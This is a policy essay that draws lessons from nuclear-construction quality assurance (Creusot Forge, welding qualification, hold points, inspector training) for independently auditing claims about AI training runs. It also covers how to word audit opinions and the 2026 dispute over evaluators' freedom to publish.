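Creusot Forge, in eastern France, makes large steel parts for reactors in several countries. In 2014, its owner, Areva, tested metal from a part similar to the top and bottom of the new reactor vessel at Flamanville. The steel contained too much carbon in places, which made it less tough than required. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, made this public in April 2015 and asked Areva to review the quality of the forge's work.

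Areva brought in an outside auditor, but ASN considered the first review too limited and told the company to look further back. In May 2016, ASN disclosed that Areva had found irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files, some from as early as 1965. About 50 of the parts they covered were thought to be in operating French reactors. The files contained inconsistencies, changes or omissions in manufacturing details and test results. Some had been marked with bars at the forge, which suggests that staff knew they were unusual.

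Areva initially said that the irregularities didn't cast doubt on the strength of the parts, and later reviews found that many didn't affect safety. One of the more serious cases involved a steam generator at Fessenheim 2. Creusot hadn't cut enough metal from the end of the ingot, where impurities can collect, and hadn't told ASN. ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate in July 2016, and the reactor stayed shut until 2018 while the operator gathered evidence that the part was safe.

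## What carries over from nuclear construction to model training

Several writers have compared AI with the nuclear industry, though mostly with parts of it other than construction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical regime in which chip factories would report their stocks of AI chips and chip-making machines and admit inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before a large training run. Nuclear plants also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe.

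No published work appears to compare a training run with quality assurance on a construction site, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| Feature | Nuclear construction | Training run | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written acceptance criteria | Codes set limits for most checks | The parties can agree limits for files and chip-hours, but many safety properties have none | Partly |
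| Traceability of inputs | A number on the pipe leads to the steel certificate | Hashes and provenance records do the same for files, but copied text carries no number | Well, for recorded files |
| Hold points | Work waits for a signature | A run can stop at a checkpoint while the chips stand idle | Well, at a cost |
| Qualified procedures | A broken test weld covers a defined range of conditions | Small trial runs cover a range that nobody has defined | For some software only |
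| Independent measurement | Inspectors use their own gauges, and a second reader can check an X-ray | Cloud providers and electricity meters supply some figures, but the developer's software supplies most | Partly |
| Speed of change | Drawings change often, welding methods slowly | Code, data and methods can all change during one run | Poorly |
| Altering records | Forgers in South Korea went undetected for years | An administrator can rewrite a log, unless an outsider holds its hash | Better than paper if sealed early |
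| Re-examining hidden work | Somebody has to cut out the weld or break the concrete | An auditor can replay a segment if the developer saved enough | Better than concrete |

### Training as a special process

The closest parallel is with welding. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Control of Processes* (1988), a procedure for the Yucca Mountain nuclear-waste project, defines a special process as one whose result depends heavily on the control of the process, the operator's skill or both. It must also be hard to tell whether the finished item has the specified quality by inspecting or testing it.

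Training meets the first condition, as the discarded Apertus run showed. Whether it meets the second depends on the quality in question. Anyone with access to a model can test how well it solves equations, but can't reliably tell from its answers how it was trained. For most training-run claims, then, training is a special process.

Nuclear builders qualify the procedure, the people and the equipment before the work starts. NRC's *Welding, Nondestructive Examination, and Pre-Service Inspection* (2026), which took effect in July, has inspectors check these controls, from the welder's qualification to the heat treatment after welding.

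A developer could similarly qualify the software that removes a model's reasoning before grading. Before the run, a specialist would plant an unusual phrase in the reasoning of test examples and check that it reaches no grader, as described earlier. If the software passed, that version would be qualified for those graders. During the audit, a generalist would compare hashes to check that the run used the qualified version, and look for graders that the test hadn't covered. This is much like checking that a welder's qualification was valid on the day of the weld. One specialist's test can therefore serve several runs.

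The parallel is weaker when the procedure is the training recipe itself. A test weld uses up a short length of pipe, and metallurgists know which changes in steel or thickness require a new test. The equivalent for training would be a small trial run, but nobody can say in general how far its results apply to larger runs. In the Apertus project, small trials favoured a learning rate that failed at full size. A full-size trial would cost as much as the run it was meant to qualify.

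Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory applied its rules for special processes only to engineered items. Scientific investigations still needed controls such as instructions or checklists, but not qualified procedures. Training a leading model is partly engineering and partly research. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes AI development as iterative and often experimental.

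It therefore seems sensible to qualify the parts that stay much the same from run to run, such as the screening script, the grading software and the token counter. An auditor could ask only for good records of the experimental parts. ASME's *Quality Assurance Requirements for Nuclear Facility Applications* (2013), an edition of the standard known as NQA-1, provides some precedent for this because it has separate guidance on a graded approach to research and development.

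### The missing pass mark

Nuclear inspectors usually have a written limit to apply. Varma and Malushte's *Nuclear Construction Quality Requirements for RC, SC, and Steel Structures* gives an example for curing, the period when workers keep fresh concrete warm and moist while it hardens. One way to pass is to show that samples hardened on site reach at least 85% of the strength of matching samples hardened under standard conditions. Samples that reach only 84% fail this test regardless of who inspects them. Engineers can also calculate how weaker concrete would affect the wall.

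A generalist could confirm by sampling that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, but no standard defines whether the acceptable limit is 8%, 1.5%, or zero. Even the Redwood Research reviewer could only estimate the harm from OpenAI's similar mistake.

Developers' safety policies rarely supply the missing limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of 12 developers. The weakest area of risk treatment was assurance processes, meaning measures against losing control of a model. OpenAI scored highest in this area with 30%, and nine developers scored 10% or less. OpenAI described what such measures should ensure, for example that "the model is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", but this is a goal for the model's behavior and not a measurable threshold. To test it, an auditor would have to know which tasks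 count, how many attempts the model gets and what success rate would make it "capable".

The contrast with nuclear construction is smaller than it looks. Varma and Malushte point out that nobody has validated nuclear quality rules against a framework for structural reliability, and that there is no definitive correlation between a structure's intended reliability and how much inspection it gets. They add that many of the rules have a reputation for being onerous and possibly outdated. Engineers can relate the strength of a concrete sample to the load a wall will carry, but they can't say how much safer the whole inspection programme makes the plant.

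AI developers and regulators could likewise agree on provisional limits before they fully understand the risks. This would let auditors start work, but people might soon forget that the limits were provisional and assume that a training run that passed the audit was safe.

The lack of an agreed limit is less of an obstacle to checking a training-run claim than to judging safety. An auditor who finds no exposed reasoning in a random sample of about 3,000 attempts can be 95% confident that graders saw it in fewer than 0.1% of all attempts. The auditor doesn't need to know whether 0.1% is harmless. But a reader of the audit learns only that the developer's claim is probably true, whereas a utility learns something about the safety of a pipe when its weld passes inspection.

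### Concrete can't be replayed

NQA-1 has a long list of inspections to complete before workers pour concrete, including checks of the formwork and the splices in the steel bars. If the hardened surface has voids or a honeycomb texture, someone has to remove concrete to find out how far the damage goes, according to Varma and Malushte.

Training is easier to recheck than construction because an auditor can copy a checkpoint, give it to a second auditor and replay the same segment twice without damaging the original. For a model with 70 billion weights, a checkpoint complete enough for a replay takes up roughly a terabyte, at 12 to 16 bytes per weight. A hundred of them would fit on about five large hard disks, so the cost of storage is not a good reason to discard them.

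An administrator can rewrite a digital log so that it looks exactly like an original, with none of the telltale marks found on Creusot Forge's paper files. But if an outsider holds hashes of the log made during the run, an auditor can use them to expose the change, much as South Korea's regulator exposed altered cable test results by comparing them with the originals.

A hash can't show that a record was true when the developer sealed it, so the auditor still needs figures from outside the company, such as the hours logged by the cloud provider. Someone also has to make the comparison, which in South Korea happened only after a tip.

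The fast pace of AI development also makes audits harder. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. This is mainly a problem for claims about current practice, because the history of a finished run doesn't change. Standards are also harder to write because, as Adelard notes, any definition of good practice in AI development may quickly go out of date.

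### What nuclear inspectors have to know

The entry requirements for nuclear inspectors suggest that inspection takes deep expertise, even though someone who accepts a weld usually couldn't design a reactor. To qualify as an Authorized Nuclear Inspector, a candidate must already hold the National Board's ordinary inspector's commission. The candidate must also complete a course and have either at least a year of work related to the ASME code or a year as a trainee under a nuclear inspector. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and lasts four hours, and the National Board sets a separate one for inspectors of concrete.

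Other inspectors face similar demands. NRC's *Construction Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2017) has the agency's staff study federal regulations, industry codes and the document that controls the plant's design. CSWIP's *Nuclear Welding Inspection Technicians* (2026), a British certification scheme, expects technicians to interpret test results and know the scope and limitations of the method they qualify in.

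Nuclear weld inspectors are specialists in a method of inspection, not in reactors. Their exams can be fairly short because engineers have spent decades writing detailed codes that specify which welds to reject and why. Inspectors have to apply those rules correctly but don't have to derive them. A generalist who spent a year learning to audit training runs would have no comparable code to study. The nuclear example is therefore a better argument for turning specialist knowledge into standards and qualifications than for doing without that knowledge.

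Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, similar to the National Board's system. Compute accounting would be a natural first specialty because most of its arithmetic is settled enough to write an exam about. Grading software would be harder because the examiners would first have to agree on how to test it well.

Even a mature system of qualifications doesn't guarantee enough qualified people. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* describes a shortage of suitably qualified staff in the UK, which it attributes to the lack of new plants in previous decades.

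### How the nuclear industry checks software

A training run is a computation, so the nuclear industry's rules for software are in some ways a closer comparison than its rules for welds. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. For important systems, people independent of the developers repeat some of the verification and validation.

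In the UK, the case for a computer-based system has two "legs", as Adelard explains. The first is production excellence, in which the supplier shows that it followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which someone else thoroughly assesses whether the system is fit for purpose. An auditor of a training run could divide the evidence the same way, with the developer's records as the first leg and replays, samples and outside measurements as the second.

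According to Adelard, researchers are still studying how much weight to give each leg. This matters to anyone copying the scheme for AI, because a developer will usually find it much easier to supply its own evidence than to let an assessor in.

Adelard finds that both legs are weak when the system contains a trained model. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement through the design to code and a test. A trained model has no complete specification. If somebody could state the right output for every input, an ordinary program could probably do the job. The training data serves as the specification instead, and nobody can trace a particular requirement to particular weights.

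Repairs are difficult for the same reason. Engineers who retrain a model to correct one mistake may change its behavior everywhere, so they have to repeat all the tests. Independent testing doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can behave well on two similar inputs and badly on one between them. Adelard concludes that, except in the simplest applications, no one can currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. A nuclear site might still justify using one if the component reduced overall risk.

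The regulator's own trials are a little more encouraging. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) examined two proposed uses of AI to interpret images and found no fundamental reason that either would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR acknowledges there may be no recognised consensus on how to assure such systems, and says the report is not a formal regulatory position.

Adelard and ONR both address how a trained model will behave in a nuclear installation. Most training-run claims are about what the training software did, which is an easier question. The programs that load data, screen it, route answers to graders and schedule jobs are conventional software. Engineers can trace a specification such as "No grader receives any of the reasoning" to particular lines of code and test it. Nuclear software practice should therefore carry over much better to these programs than to the model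 they produce. Adelard similarly notes that existing techniques can still check the code that implements an AI algorithm. It adds that developers need strict control over versions of their data and models to make results reproducible.

AI may also have written some of this code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) starts from NQA-1's approach to software, which requires a documented process, qualified people and a link from each objective to its tests. It proposes that programmers record the AI's role with each change to the code, and that changes with heavier AI involvement get more review. Automated checks would look for errors that don't cause a visible failure. A generalist could easily sample these records to see whether the required reviews took place, but it would still take a specialist to judge whether a reviewer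 understood the change.

### Hold points for a training run

Others have already proposed stopping points for AI training. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval system in which a regulator would inspect runs in progress. The regulator could force a pause if, for example, a model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was likely to improve substantially. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes first requiring companies to notify the government of large runs, and perhaps eventually requiring approval in advance.

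These proposals are about whether a run is too dangerous to start or continue. Hold points could also serve the narrower purpose of preserving evidence for an auditor. One possible set would be:

| Before the developer may | The auditor confirms | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start pre-training | The list of datasets is final, an outsider holds the hashes, and the screening script has passed its test | A generalist, with a specialist for the script |
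| Go beyond the first 1% of the run | The files opened match the list, tokens and chip-hours roughly agree, and one segment replays correctly | A generalist, with a specialist for the replay |
| Start reinforcement learning, or add a grader | No reasoning reaches any grader in the planted-phrase test | A specialist, with a generalist watching |
| Move to any later stage | The reviewers signed off the same checkpoint that the next stage will load | A generalist |
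| Release the model | The hash matches the last approved checkpoint, and somebody has resolved every recorded fault | A generalist, with a specialist for technical faults |

The check at 1% would probably have caught the missing text in the discarded Apertus run, because the log would have contained no files from whole categories on the list. It might not have caught the excessive learning rate.

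If 20,000 chips wait a day for an inspector, the developer loses 480,000 chip-hours, worth almost $1 million at $2 an hour. Most hold points should therefore fall between stages, when engineers may be changing the set-up anyway. Auditors could also limit the cost by borrowing a distinction from the rules for steel structures. Varma and Malushte distinguish "perform" checks, which inspectors must do for every joint or member, from "observe" checks, which they do at random without delaying the work. In a training run, the test of the graders would be a "perform" check, while samples of the log could be "observe" checks.

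A training run should also need fewer hold points than a building, because later training doesn't hide an earlier checkpoint if the developer keeps it. The auditor can examine that checkpoint later, as long as the developer accepts that it may have to discard the work that followed. A hold point is still useful when a mistake would spread into data for other models.

Somebody also has to make sure that work stops at a hold point. NRC inspectors check that welding procedures adequately control hold points and design changes. A developer's scheduler could block the next training stage until the auditor provides a digital signature. This would avoid the problem at Vogtle, where some contractors had no procedure for what to do when an inspector was absent. An administrator could still bypass the scheduler, so the auditor would need an outside record of chip use to detect a bypass.

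Before any of this could work across several developers, they would have to agree on:

- what a list of datasets must contain, and which computations belong to one run
- what a checkpoint must include so that an auditor can replay from it
- who may sign a hold point, and how quickly
- what happens after a failed check, including who may accept a fault as it is and with what justification
- which changes to code, data or hardware cancel an earlier test.

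The first two are mostly matters of format, and open projects such as Apertus could supply drafts. The last is much harder. Welding codes can list such changes because engineers have learned which ones matter by breaking many welds. Training has no agreed list yet, and until it does, a specialist will have to decide each time whether an earlier test still applies.

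## Writing the audit opinion

After the last check, the auditor has to summarize months of evidence in a few sentences for people who will never see the evidence itself. Financial auditors use standard wording so that readers can tell a clean result from a doubtful one. International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) sets out what auditors of company accounts must write when something is wrong or missing. International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) covers most other kinds of claim, so it would suit a training run better, but its forms of conclusion are much the same.

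### Four forms of opinion

An auditor who finds a claim correct in all material respects gives an unmodified opinion. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the claim. If there is a material problem, the form of the opinion depends on what the problem is and how much of the claim it affects.

| Problem | Confined to one part of the claim | Pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
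| The evidence shows an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim except for a matter named in the report. In an adverse opinion, the auditor says the claim is wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. A problem is pervasive if it affects the whole claim, or a part so large or basic that accepting the rest would mean little.

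When managers refuse access, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to reconsider, then raise the matter with the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If a developer withholds its scheduler log, its cloud provider might still confirm the hours. If the other evidence is good enough, the auditor can still issue an unmodified opinion. If it isn't, the auditor qualifies the opinion or disclaims it, depending on how much the missing records could matter. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the claim is wrong, so refusal alone never justifies one, however suspicious it looks.

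Under ISA 705, an auditor in the pervasive case should resign if that is practical and legal, and disclaim only if it isn't. This order seems wrong for a training-run audit that regulators or customers are waiting for, because they would learn from a disclaimer, but not from a quiet resignation, that the developer wouldn't open its records.

The same gap in the records can be minor for one claim and pervasive for another. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips withholds the records of a site with 3% of its capacity. If the claim is about the total chip-hours the company used in a year, the auditor can qualify the opinion for that site. If the claim is that the company carried out no undisclosed run above the EU's main threshold, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion, because that site could supply almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for three such runs.

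### One run, three claims

Suppose a developer claims that a finished run used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that it did not use the *Gazette*'s archive, and that no grader received the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

For the first claim, the cloud provider confirms 4.5 million H100-hours. A specialist compares the run with similar ones and puts its utilisation between 35% and 45%. At the chip's 16-bit peak, this gives between 5.6 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or from 11% below the developer's figure to 14% above it. Both sides had agreed beforehand to accept a difference of up to 15%, so the auditor can write:

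> In our opinion, the company's figure of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this run is correct to within 15%.

The opinion would be misleading if it said, "We verified that the company's training compute is below the EU threshold," even though the highest estimate is below 10^25. The EU also counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, which the auditor didn't examine, and "the company's training compute" could include every other run.

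For the second claim, the auditor draws 300,000 documents at random from the 5 billion in the run's storage log. A specialist's program compares them with the archive and finds no shared passage of 40 words or more. The conclusion is:

> We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the documents in this run's storage log contain a passage of 40 or more words from the *Gazette*.

Suppose the opinion instead said, "We examined 300,000 documents and found nothing from the *Gazette*." This would be true, but it could mislead readers because 300,000 sounds like a lot. It is only 0.006% of the documents, and as many as 50,000 articles could remain. The wording also leaves out that the program could not recognise reworded articles. If the developer insists on an opinion that the run used no articles, the auditor has to disclaim, because no sample of this size could support that.

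The developer refuses to show the auditor its grading code or the requests it sent to graders, calling both trade secrets. Instead, the head of reinforcement learning signs a statement that no grader received the reasoning. Under the international auditing standards, a written representation is never sufficient evidence by itself. The auditor therefore writes:

> The company told us in writing that no grader received the model's reasoning, but we could not test this and give no opinion on it.

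It would also be true to write "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that any grader received the model's reasoning", but this would be misleading because the developer didn't let the auditor look. This is the usual wording for limited assurance, so readers who recognise it will assume that the auditor did enough work to have a reasonable chance of noticing a problem.

The auditor could instead give one opinion on all three claims. It would probably be qualified, but a reader who cares mainly about the graders might think the gap was pervasive. If the auditor disclaimed an opinion on the whole, ISA 705 would also rule out a clean opinion on the compute figure in the same report. Separate conclusions are clearer, and ISAE 3000 allows them. But the developer can quote the first in a press release and leave out the third, so the contract should require the developer to publish all three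 together.

### What the report has to disclose

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must summarise the work in enough detail for readers to understand the conclusion, and state the criteria, the assurance level and any significant limitations. Desai argues that customers may mistake a narrow favorable finding for a broader endorsement unless they know what the assessor left out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls for evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

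For the invented run, the main disclosures could fit on half a page.

| Disclosure | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Access | The cloud provider's confirmation, the storage log and all the training text, but no grading code or stored requests |
| Sample size | 300,000 of 5 billion documents |
| Who chose the sample | The auditor, at random |
| Specialist work | The estimate of utilisation and the search for shared passages |
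| Representations accepted | That no grader received the reasoning, and that nobody deleted entries from the storage log |
| Exclusions | Other runs, the generation of synthetic data, and reworded articles |
| Events that end the conclusions | A change to the released weights, or the discovery of missing log entries or chip-hours |

The second representation is easy to overlook. In this example, the developer's own staff ran the storage system, so they could have deleted the record of an embarrassing dataset before the auditor arrived. The 95% figure accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for that risk. Readers need to know that the second conclusion also relies on the developer's word, although much less than the third does.

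Financial auditors normally can't mention a specialist in an unmodified report, because readers might think the auditor is sharing responsibility. ISAE 3000 allows a mention if the wording doesn't suggest this. For training runs, it's better to disclose the specialist's role, because readers can't assume an audit firm employs anyone who can read training code.

### When a conclusion lapses

*Audit Cards* lists "obsolescence criteria", the circumstances in which the results no longer apply, among the things an evaluator should report. An expiry date works for systems that keep changing. For example, Desai cites a new scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. An expiry date makes less sense for a finished training run, because its history doesn't change.

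The model that the conclusion appears to describe can change. If the developer fine-tunes it next month, the compute figure will still be correct for the original run but too low for the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning data may include the *Gazette*. The report should therefore give the hash of the weights it covers.

New evidence can also undermine a conclusion after the opinion is published. Suppose an auditor tests a sample of what graders received and gives an unmodified opinion, and the developer's own scan later finds that one grader had read the reasoning. Financial auditors who learn of such a fact after publication have to discuss it with the company and decide whether to amend the report. If the company won't warn its readers, the auditor has to try to stop them from relying on the old opinion. An AI auditor's contract would need to give it the right to do the same and require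 the developer to report what it finds, because the auditor will probably no longer be on site.

### The dispute over publication

An auditor's careful wording helps readers only if the developer lets the auditor publish the opinion unchanged. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

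The companies' main concern is trade secrets. According to Reuters' sources, they worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would be a serious constraint in such a small profession. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, and financial auditors also have to keep their clients' secrets.

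On 5 October, according to the sources, both companies still wanted strict editorial control, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

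Anthropic's exception for new firms is especially relevant to generalist auditors, because a large accounting firm entering this field would presumably count as new. A right to comment is useful because it lets developers correct factual mistakes, but a right to approve is much harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A developer could withhold approval until the auditor softened a qualification.

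Evaluators object that a company's most valuable secrets may be the facts a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

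Employees who help evaluators may need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, predates the dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it in 2025 to set minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, as described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators should decide the scope and methods of their work and how to present the results, and should have enough access, computing power and time. The standard therefore favors the evaluators on publication, since a developer that can rewrite a conclusion controls how the results appear.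 But autonomy over presentation doesn't settle whether a particular number is a trade secret, which is likely to be the issue in most arguments over redaction.

Adan and colleagues also argue that the right to publish isn't enough if a company can cut off the evaluator's access afterwards. They propose written terms that run for several years and state how long access lasts and how to renew it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommends clear access rights, so that a developer can't restrict a review once it has begun, and warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could damage their credibility.

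The report on the Hugging Face breach illustrates both problems. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from it. METR opens the report by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. This is a good model for other auditors, because readers learn whether the redactions matter without learning what was redacted. According to Reuters, though, the researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their drafting and editing. A statement about redactions can't show how much a report changed for that reason.

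Auditors can take practical steps to address some of the companies' fears. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also wrote a private report for each company, separate from the public one.

A sensible rule for a training-run audit would be that the developer may remove evidence from the opinion but not statements of its limits. In the invented run, the developer could hide the number of chips, the cloud provider's name and the reasons for the specialist's estimate of utilisation. If the total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP were also secret, the auditor could still state that this run used less than 10^25 FLOP. But deleting "for this run" or "we could not test this" could make an accurate conclusion misleading without adding a false statement.
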